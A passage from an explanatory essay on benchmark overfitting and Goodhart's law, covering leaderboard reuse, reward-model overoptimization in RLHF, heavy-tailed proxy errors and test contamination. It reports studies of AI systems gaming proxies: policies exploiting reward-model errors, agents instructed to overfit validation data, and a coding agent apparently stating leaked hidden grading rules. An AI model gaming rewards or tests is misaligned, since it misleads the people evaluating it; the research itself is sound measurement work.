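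This is better evidence than the re-created image tests, because no new source of items confuses the comparison. But Kaggle contestants know that the private score decides who wins, so they have a reason not to optimize for the public one, and Kaggle limits how often they may submit. A company that advertises its score on a public benchmark faces neither restraint. Both studies also graded old and new items the same way, so neither measured the proxy gap.

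### Why the damage stayed small

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers protect themselves from overfitting without meaning to. If they use the test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, they are in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand.

Mania and colleagues offer another explanation, that the models resemble one another. They compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. Two models agree on an image if both classify it correctly or both get it wrong. If their errors had been independent, models with these accuracies would have agreed on 62 percent of images on average, but they agreed on 85 percent. Their errors are therefore correlated, which, as in the previous section, makes it less likely that the top model won by luck.

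Mania and colleagues used this similarity between models to calculate how many models ImageNet's 50,000 test images can reliably evaluate. Under the ordinary bound, about 257,000 models fixed in advance could each get a score within one point of their true accuracy, with 95 percent probability. Accounting for the similarity raises that number about fourfold. It rises to around 100 million if they also assume that some images are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest, though they acknowledge that this assumption is not exactly true.

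These figures are for models fixed in advance. When developers adjust their models in response to scores, the proof also requires that all the models they might have reached resemble one another, which is much harder to check. Some supporting evidence comes from an automated search for better image classifiers, in which each choice depended on earlier results. Twenty randomly chosen candidates from the search agreed with each other on 97.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images.

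Mania and colleagues see the explanations as complementary. They also cite work by Feldman and colleagues suggesting that overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers, and work by Zrnic and Hardt on developers who make limited use of older results.

A further explanation, in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), starts from the idea that a successful training method usually comes down to a few familiar choices, such as the type of network and the learning schedule. A description that short has little room for facts about particular test items. AI agents that do machine-learning research make this explanation testable because, while a human researcher can't forget what they learned from the test scores, one can start a fresh copy of an agent that has never seen them.

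Bertran and colleagues' main experiment had three stages, each run by an instance of the AI model Claude Opus. An explorer trained models and used their scores on a validation set (a set of items for comparing candidates) to decide what to try next. A compressor then summarized the explorer's method in at most 32 tokens, or pieces of words. A reproducer tried to match the explorer's result using only this summary and the training data. Across eight datasets, the researchers tested 41 of the models that had given explorers a new best score. In 38 cases, the reproducer beat the explorer's score or came within 5 percent of it. With an empty summary, it did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short summaries did carry useful information.

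They also limited the explorer's feedback to a single bit after each attempt, showing whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, explorers with this feedback did as well as those with full scores, or slightly better. The number of possible histories is again small. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh. With 5,000 validation items, the resulting margin of error at the seventh improvement is about 4.7 points, and a sharper calculation for classification tasks reduces it further.

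Bertran and colleagues tested whether the method could detect overfitting by giving explorers direct access to the validation items and telling them to maximize the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the explorer's validation score was more than 10 percent better than its score on a separate set it never saw. In all 38 of these cases, reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer. They failed in only 6 of the other 64.

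This supports the explanation, although the deliberate overfitting was crude, and subtler forms might be harder to catch. The guarantee from a short summary is also much weaker than the experimental results. For 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and a validation set of 5,000 items, the formula allows an error of almost 20 points. The guarantee applies directly only to the reproducer's model, not to the explorer's. Bertran and colleagues add that an agent could have memorized validation items during its original training, so the summary or the single bit would not be its only source of information about them. They consider this unlikely in their experiments but do not rule it out.

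### Leaderboards with many criteria

The Ladder depends on having one record to beat. Many benchmarks for language models report a separate score for each task, and users who care about different tasks will disagree about which model is best. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) asked what happens when a leaderboard must be accurate for all of these users.

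One of their examples, put in percentages, has three models and two tasks. The first model has error rates of 10 and 90 percent on the two tasks, the second has 40 and 40, and the third has 90 and 10. If the tasks count equally, the average error rates are 50, 40 and 50 percent, so the third model sets no record and the Ladder reveals nothing new about it. But a user who cares only about the second task would rank the third model first, and a leaderboard that also serves this user has to reveal something about it. As the number of tasks grows, the number of models that can take the lead by a clear margin under some weighting of the tasks grows exponentially. The leaderboard then has to release new information about the hidden items far more often, and an attacker can exploit each release.

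Their main theorem concerns the number of test items needed to keep the best score accurate to within a fixed error, for every weighting of d criteria and for k submissions that may depend on earlier feedback:

- For any fixed number of criteria, the required number of items grows as log k, as it does for models fixed in advance.
- Once d exceeds a constant times log k, it grows as √k.

Allouah and Duchi call this a phase transition. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The best known methods for answering arbitrary adaptive questions about a hidden dataset also need data at the √k rate, so with enough criteria, tracking only the best model no longer reduces the amount of test data needed. Between the two cases, that amount rises exponentially with d. The √k rate remains even if the leaderboard only names an approximately best model and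 gives no scores. Restricting users to comparing models on one criterion at a time does help, because the √k rate then sets in only when the number of criteria is roughly proportional to k.

The theorem describes the worst case and does not specify the constants, so it does not show whether five or ten tasks are already too many for a real leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi therefore attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. They chose two language models that tended to fail on different questions and generated thousands of random rules for sending each question to one model or the other. Each rule counted as a submission. As in the boosting attack, they kept the rules that received favorable feedback and combined them by majority vote into a final submission. They then scored this submission on questions not used in the attack.

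Allouah and Duchi compared two kinds of feedback. Overall feedback revealed a submission's average score only if it set a new record. Task-by-task feedback revealed a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The table shows their results from 250 trials per benchmark. The score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the best published score and the best score on the unused questions. The table gives its 90th percentile. A false winner is a final submission that ranks first on the attacked questions but not on the unused ones.

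| Benchmark | Score gap, task-by-task | Score gap, overall | False winners, task-by-task | False winners, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |

No final submission ranked first on the unused questions in any trial. Task-by-task feedback produced more false winners on every benchmark, but overall feedback also produced many on three of the four. These results don't refute the Ladder, because overall feedback in these trials revealed every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4 percent with overall feedback but only to 66.8 percent with task-by-task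 feedback. Larger margins reduced false winners further but also risked hiding real improvements.

Allouah and Duchi also designed a Frontier Ladder. It keeps a model's scores only if the model beats the earlier ones by a margin under at least one allowed weighting of the criteria, and it adds random noise to what it publishes. This restores the log k rate when there are few criteria, but no method can restore it when there are many.

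The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, nearly all of them random. Ordinary developers do not work like this, and Allouah and Duchi say they do not know how often the weakness affects normal model development. Similar models and simple training methods may limit the damage on these leaderboards too. But the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle come from tests with a single main score, so they are weak evidence about benchmarks where developers follow ten scores at once. To find out how much normal development overfits these benchmarks, researchers would have to trace which task scores guided the design of later models and check whether the gains on those tasks persist on new items from the same source.

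## Optimizing a score beyond the range where it was checked

Fresh test items do not show how well a grader works on answers unlike those used to check it. Suppose a team checks an automatic essay grader on essays of 200 to 400 words. Longer essays in this range tend to be better, and the grader has learned to mark them higher. A developer then trains a language model to maximize its marks from the grader, and the model starts writing padded 2,000-word essays.

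This is extremal Goodhart, because the essays are outside the range where the marks tracked quality. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of height and basketball. Taller people tend to be better players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces to walk.

### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart. The first is model insufficiency, in which the proxy is a simplified version of the goal that is roughly right where somebody fitted it and wrong elsewhere:

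M = G(s) + G′(s)

In this formula, s is the state of the world (in the example, an essay) and G′ is the error due to the simplification. Let x be an essay's length in hundreds of words, and suppose its true quality is 10x − x²/2. Between 200 and 400 words, the straight line 4 + 7x is within half a point of the true quality, so a grader that uses this line looks excellent there. At 1,000 words, quality peaks at 50, but the line predicts 74. At 2,000 words, quality is back to zero, and the line predicts 144.

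The second form is a change of regime, in which the relation itself differs beyond some value a:

G = M + u if M ≤ a, and G = M + v if M > a

Someone could know exactly how a score relates to the quality it is meant to measure within the range that was checked, and still know nothing about how the two relate beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage in the usual way. The relation can also change near a benchmark's maximum score, where faulty tasks may account for most of the remaining failures.

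The same curve applies to short and long essays, so more data on short essays could in principle correct the straight line, though the curve is hard to see in a narrow range. If the relationship itself changes at a threshold *a*, only data from beyond *a* will help.

### When more searching starts to hurt

Garrabrant's mathematical example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* starts with a proxy and a goal that follow a correlated normal distribution. He then removes every point beyond a fixed distance from the center. Someone draws points at random from those that remain and keeps the one with the highest proxy value.

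The table shows this for a correlation of 0.8, where the proxy and the goal each have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 before the cut. The boundary is at a distance of 3, so the cut removes fewer than 3 percent of the points.

| Points drawn | Winner's average proxy value | Winner's average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
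| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Searching more points finds winners with higher goal values, up to about 100 points. After that, the winner's proxy value keeps rising while its goal value falls. At a proxy value of 2.9, the boundary allows a goal value of at most √(3² − 2.9²), or 0.77, and at 3 it allows only zero. The result now depends on this limit rather than on the correlation. A boundary like this could arise if improving the proxy and improving the goal draw on the same limited resource, such as a team's time.

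Without the boundary, the best of a million points would have a proxy value of about 4.9 and a goal of about 3.9. The proxy would still overstate the goal, but only because of selection noise, and searching harder would never make the result worse. Garrabrant uses this contrast to separate extremal from regressional Goodhart. His remedy for the extremal kind is to choose an option whose proxy value is high but not far outside the region where people learned to trust the proxy. It is hard to know where to stop, because a random sample of 100 points would show a strong correlation and no sign of the decline.

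### Where overfitting belongs

Garrabrant's essay links overfitting to both regressional and extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant instead mention underfitting, where a model is too simple to capture the real relation, as a common source of extremal Goodhart in machine learning. These claims are compatible because they describe different situations.

When a team picks the best of 20 finished models, the winner's excess score is selection noise, which is regressional Goodhart. Training a single flexible model instead searches all the possible settings of its parameters, using its score on the training data as the proxy. For most settings, this score is close to the score on new data. But a large model also has settings that reproduce every training answer, including the mistakes in the answer key, and training may find them. The two scores are then no longer close, as in extremal Goodhart.

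Underfitting doesn't necessarily create a sample gap. The straight line would be wrong for a 2,000-word essay even if it were fitted to a million short ones, so its error is part of the proxy gap.

Whether a setting counts as extreme depends on which settings count as ordinary, and nobody has settled that. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) say that overfitting seems to be a case of Goodhart's law, but they leave open which probability distribution over a model's parameters would let their theory predict overfitting.

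Learned reward models are a hard case because their errors come partly from finite data, and optimization then favors answers they score too highly. To build a reward model, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a neural network to predict their choices. The network gives each answer a number called the reward, and developers train a language model to produce answers with high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

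Suppose that, by chance, the preferred answers in the training comparisons often open with a compliment. The reward model overfits by learning to favor compliments, so it predicts the training comparisons better than new ones. The language model then learns to open every answer with a compliment. Its rewards are just as high on new prompts, so its score has no sample gap, and the error caused by the reward model's overfitting is entirely in the proxy gap.

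Someone therefore has to judge the answers that the language model produces after optimization, in addition to testing the reward model on new pairs of ordinary answers. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) likewise treats reward overfitting and overoptimization as separate problems. It shows that the standard way of fitting a reward model finds the true reward when given unlimited comparisons from a fixed source. When the comparisons are few and spread unevenly over the possible answers, the fitted reward can be badly wrong.

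### The gold-reward experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of optimizing against a proxy reward model. Asking people to judge every optimized answer would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one to which it gave the higher reward. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against these proxies and tracked how the gold reward changed.

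They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method shifted the distribution of answers from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For best-of-n sampling, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

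The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

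They also varied the size of the models and the amount of data:

- With 90,000 training comparisons, β shrank smoothly as the proxy model grew, so larger proxies withstood more optimization.
- With the proxy's size fixed, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β followed no clean pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.
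- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so KL divergence was not an equally good measure of optimization pressure for both methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier.

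Gao and colleagues linked their results to the four Goodhart variants. They attributed the difference between α and the steeper slope of the proxy reward to regressional Goodhart. Since this would not normally make the gold reward fall, they expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible for the decline and for β. Their example was a proxy that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keeps rewarding length where it no longer helps. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, and thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart. These attributions are interpretations, because two fitted coefficients are not enough to identify a mechanism.

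The results also bear on the dispute over overfitting. Larger proxies trained on the same data did better, whereas we would expect them to do worse if the proxies had failed mainly because they were flexible enough to memorize chance features of the comparisons. This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's emphasis on underfitting. More data helped too, so a shortage of comparisons also contributed to the failures. A single pass over four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, while four passes over the same comparisons instead of one left it unchanged. These results don't rule out overfitting, because very large networks often predict new data well even when they could memorize all their training data.

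The gold model in the experiment is also only a proxy for what people want, and its errors may resemble those of the smaller models. An answer that exploits a weakness they share would count as a success.

### What later studies added

The rise and fall can also occur without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on the comparisons.

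Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and limits the KL divergence to K, the average gain in gold reward is at most

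σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt.

A policy with no information about the rewards gets an average answer. Moving a distance K away from it can raise the expected reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The t that minimizes this bound gives a limit of σ√(2K), which matches the initial rise in the gold-reward experiment. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the developer can't do better than pick the best relevant answer among them, and the limit of √(2 ln n) standard deviations for the luckiest of n equal models applies here too.

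Adding comparisons therefore raises the limit set by the data very slowly. If every answer is relevant, that limit is 3.9 standard deviations with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million. The formula also suggests how far to optimize, since increasing the KL divergence well beyond ln(pM) brings no further gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve based on log M explained almost as much, 99.0 percent, and √(log M) fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern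 persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser.

The theory predicts a ceiling on the gold reward but does not explain why the gold reward falls. Its upper bound is the same for any proxy. The proxy in its proofs is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it never lowers the gold reward on average. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw must therefore come from proxies that make worse use of their data. In the new experiments, Aouad and colleagues did not use human judgments or train the language model, and they leave both to future work.

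Developers can also collect data in rounds. After some optimization, they gather comparisons of the new answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds raise the final gold reward by βd log k if the reinforcement learning formula holds in every round and the distances add up. The gain comes entirely from the β term, because the new comparisons cover the region that optimization has just reached. They warned that this could hold only up to some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the approach in simulations with a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. This result modestly supports the extremal explanation, since new comparisons could also correct other kinds of errors.

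### How the tail of the error matters

Even without extremal Goodhart, independent noise can make harder selection backfire if very large errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the proxy M as the goal G plus an error, and study the correlation between M and G among the options with the highest proxy values. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation vanishes, so that further optimization is useless, and strong when it becomes negative, so that further optimization is harmful.

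Which of these outcomes occurs depends on the error's tail, the probability of very large errors. Suppose, for example, that half of all options have a goal value of 1 and the other half have a goal value of 0. The table gives the share of good options among those with a given proxy value, for three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential error has an average of 1. The power-law error is always at least 1, and its probability density is inversely proportional to its size raised to the power 3.5.

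| Error | Proxy value 2 | Proxy value 5 | Proxy value 10 | Proxy value 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Exponential | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law | 92% | 69% | 59% | 51% |

A bad option needs an error one point larger than a good option to reach the same proxy value. If errors are normally distributed, that extra point becomes less likely as the proxy value rises, so strict selection finds the good options. If errors are exponentially distributed, the extra point is equally unlikely at every proxy value, so stricter selection doesn't increase the share of good options. If errors follow a power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a high proxy value contains almost no information about the goal, and the strictest selection does about as well as a random pick.

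El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, the correlation between proxy and goal is exactly zero once selection is strict enough. With a power-law error, the expected goal first rises and then falls back to its average, and the correlation among the top options can fall to about −0.5. The outcome depends on how the tails of the error and the goal compare. If the goal also follows a power law and has the thicker tail, a very high proxy value strongly indicates a high goal value.

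A strong overall correlation between proxy and goal offers little protection when selecting for very high scores. With power-law errors, their analysis suggests that even a correlation of 0.99 makes it risky to select more strictly than the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. They also simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms, using a measure of user satisfaction that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the algorithm it ranked first had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best algorithm scored 56,539.

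Heavy tails can also undermine the KL penalty that developers use to keep a language model close to its original behavior. A reward is heavy-tailed if very large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that with such a reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the original model.

For example, suppose one answer in a billion has a reward above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If one answer in 10¹⁸ has a reward above a million, giving such answers once in 100,000 times also adds about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. In both cases, the high-reward answers may not be good.

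In the theorem, "catastrophic" means only that the goal ends up no higher than it would without any optimization, as a commenter points out on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post that develops the same idea. Another comment there describes a 2025 result by Cassidy Laidlaw that limits the gap between proxy and true reward using another distance, the chi-squared divergence. Limiting this divergence prevents a policy from making rare answers far more common, so the result is useful mainly when the original model is already capable.

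### Errors that depend on the goal

Heavy-tailed errors may not fully explain the results for reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two openly available reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly normal, without heavy tails. If the errors had light tails and were independent of the goal, the gold reward should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors depend on the goal, because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. It acknowledges other possibilities, such as heavy tails that its search missed or that exist only in OpenAI's reward models.

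Independence is a strong assumption, and dependence between the goal and the error can have odd effects. In a counterexample from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the goal follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a goal between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, while the proxy is exact for all others. Even though the proxy is exact for the best options, at a proxy value of 5, mediocre options with large positive errors outnumber options with a goal of 5 by several thousand to one. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal cannot rise past 1, whereas it would rise without limit if every option had the same normal error distribution.

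Majka and El-Mhamdi, who dropped the assumption of independence in 2025, also changed the definitions. They look at the expected goal as well as the correlation:

| Form of Goodhart's law | Correlation among the top options | Expected goal under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below a limit short of its maximum |
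| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang called independent power-law error strong, but it is only weak under these definitions, because the goal returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that if the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence between them changes the size of the effect, but the effect is still benign. The curve that Gao and colleagues observed therefore requires something else, such as a heavy tail or a relation that changes as optimization continues.

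In their example of the strong form, an error with a lighter tail does more harm, which is the reverse of the usual advice. The error follows a power law, and the lowest possible goal value is zero. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal value shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the lowest proxy value accepted and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling m divides the expected goal value by 4 if b is 3, but by 16 if b is 5. This happens because, in this construction, a large error is even stronger evidence of a low goal value when the tail is lighter.

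For a benchmark with a maximum score, this dependence is more concerning than unlimited errors. A high correlation between scores and expert judgments across a wide range of models would not rule it out. A better check is to have experts judge answers from the newest top-scoring models and repeat this as scores rise.

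## Training that raises the score more than the ability

A developer can train a model to score higher on a benchmark, as well as search for one that scores well. If the training raises the score without improving what users care about, this is called causal Goodhart.

Suppose each model's score on a multiple-choice test is the sum of its subject knowledge and its skill at multiple-choice tests. Across models, the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 4 and 3 points. If a buyer picks a model that scored 10 points above average, then by the formula for regressional error its knowledge is probably about 10 × 16/25, or 6.4 points, above average. If a developer instead drills an average model in multiple-choice technique until it scores 10 points above average, its knowledge is still average.

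The two models' shared score is within the range where scores tracked knowledge, so the developer's problem is not extremal Goodhart. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, causal Goodhart does not occur when one picks a case that already has a high proxy value instead of acting to produce one. The essay's example is a person who notices that tall people are good at basketball and starts practicing basketball to grow taller.

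### Three causal structures

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways in which an intervention can break the relation between a metric and a goal. Each has a counterpart in benchmarks:

- Shared cause: one variable raises both the metric and the goal, and someone pushes it to its maximum. For example, skill at reading long files may raise both a bug fixer's unit-test score and the quality of its patches, so every developer trains that skill as far as possible.
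- Intermediary: the goal raises some variable, which in turn raises the metric, and someone changes that variable directly. Models that understand a problem may tend to write out their steps, and a grader may give marks for steps. A developer then trains a model to write out steps whether or not it understands the problem.
- Metric manipulation: someone sets the metric without changing anything else, like a teacher who alters pupils' grades. Training a model on the answer key comes close to this.

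Training a skill that both the score and the goal depend on improves the goal, but it makes the score less useful for comparing models later. If the skill has a variance of 4 across models, and the score and the goal each have an independent error with a variance of 1, the correlation between the score and the goal is 0.8. Once training has brought every model to the same skill level, only the errors vary, and the correlation is zero.

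Manheim and Garrabrant add that overlooking a cause of the metric does not by itself produce causal Goodhart. For the buyer in the first example, skill at multiple-choice tests is just another source of noise, but it becomes a causal problem when a developer trains that skill.

### Choosing an algorithm and training one

*Goodhart Taxonomy* argues that causal Goodhart can't arise when someone chooses between algorithms by their results on test inputs to find one that does well on random inputs, because the choice doesn't affect how well any algorithm performs. This exception seems to cover benchmarks. Garrabrant also says that he can't think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart.

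The argument is correct for finished models, because choosing among them doesn't change them. But it doesn't cover a developer who knows which tests a model will face and chooses its training data to suit them, because that choice changes the model. Even someone who only picks a model from a leaderboard may be choosing among models that developers trained for the test.

Training is arguably a kind of selection too, because it searches through possible settings of a model's parameters. Even so, how well the score reflects ability depends on whether the trained model still resembles the models in which people saw the two go together. One can check this by comparing it with models that reached the same score without special preparation. If it has less ability than they do, judging its ability requires knowing how it reached its score.

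### Memorized answers and practiced formats

Memorizing test answers and training on a test's format are both common ways to raise a model's score, but they leave different evidence. In a hypothetical example, a model can answer 60 percent of questions on some subject, however a user phrases them. One copy memorizes the answers to 30 percent of the test items. Another is trained on the test's format until it scores as high as the first.

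| Model | Published score | Fresh items in the same format | Questions in users' own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Memorized 30 percent of the test | 72 | 60 | 60 |
| Practiced the format | 72 | 72 | 60 |

Memorization creates a 12-point sample gap, which fresh items reveal. Format practice creates a proxy gap of the same size that fresh items don't reveal, because the model does as well on them as on the old ones.

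### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied the fresh-items check to GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems that OpenAI released in 2021. To create the new set, GSM1k, annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a given number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After a further audit, they kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

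GSM8K and GSM1k were hard to tell apart. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that didn't drop. Its developer is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data of its largest model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the test. Even Phi-2, which lost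 6 points, solved more than half of the GSM1k problems.

To find out whether memorization caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. One math model had a large drop but assigned a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned high probabilities but showed almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to GSM8K or used GSM8K scores to choose between versions of a model.

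GSM1k can only detect preparation that helps more with the old problems than with the new ones. Practice on thousands of short word problems should improve a model's performance on both sets, so a model whose score does not drop on the new problems may still have had special preparation.

### Contamination studies since GSM1k

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained language models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to measure the effect of leaked items. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to about zero, the same as for models that had never seen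 the test.

In this experiment the whole gain was a sample gap. Training on more fresh text reduced it, and making the models' choice of words more random removed most of it. But models this small can't solve competition problems at all, so they could gain only by memorizing. A stronger model might learn some mathematics from the same solutions.

A contaminated model's score can still look plausible. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers deliberately added test items to the last stage of its training. Further training on this data let the model match the average scores of leading models, but not far exceed them.

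When the training data are available, developers can search them for test questions. For example, *HRM-Text* (2026) looks for runs of 13 or 20 tokens that a test question shares with the training text, then checks whether overlap is associated with higher scores. Outsiders who can't see the data have to look for signs in the model's behavior that it was trained on the test.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a strict test of this kind on four base models, which have not yet been trained further as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, with any options and the reference answer, when none of this was in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 80 percent of GSM8K and 96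 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, including a typo in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced less than 1 percent of GSM8K and 9 percent of HumanEval.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

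This correction can greatly overstate the effect of memorization, because a model might have solved a leaked item anyway. The correction cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91 to 17, but only about 20 percent of the items had not leaked, so ERNIE solved about 86 percent of those. If those items were new to the model and as hard as the rest, memorization added about 5 points, not 74. But the model may have memorized some of them without reproducing them word for word, so fresh problems would give a better estimate.

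*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports signs that an AI agent had seen leaked tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden grading rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. This is weaker evidence than a recited test item, because an automatic judge identified the rules and a model could guess some of them from convention.

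The paper distinguishes such leaks from "benchmaxxing", or optimizing for a benchmark without seeing its test items. According to the paper, benchmaxxing should produce high scores that do not carry over to altered or newly written items. Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate on 89 programming tasks fell from 84 to 68 percent when the researchers changed the requirements or starting code, though the altered tasks may have been harder. Training that also helps with new items would not cause such a drop.

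### Reworded test items

Contamination can also raise scores on fresh items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched training data of the open model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", examples that share the core of a test item in different words, so a model that learns to solve the example can also solve the item. The search found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76 percent of the problems in a test drawn from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. No standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

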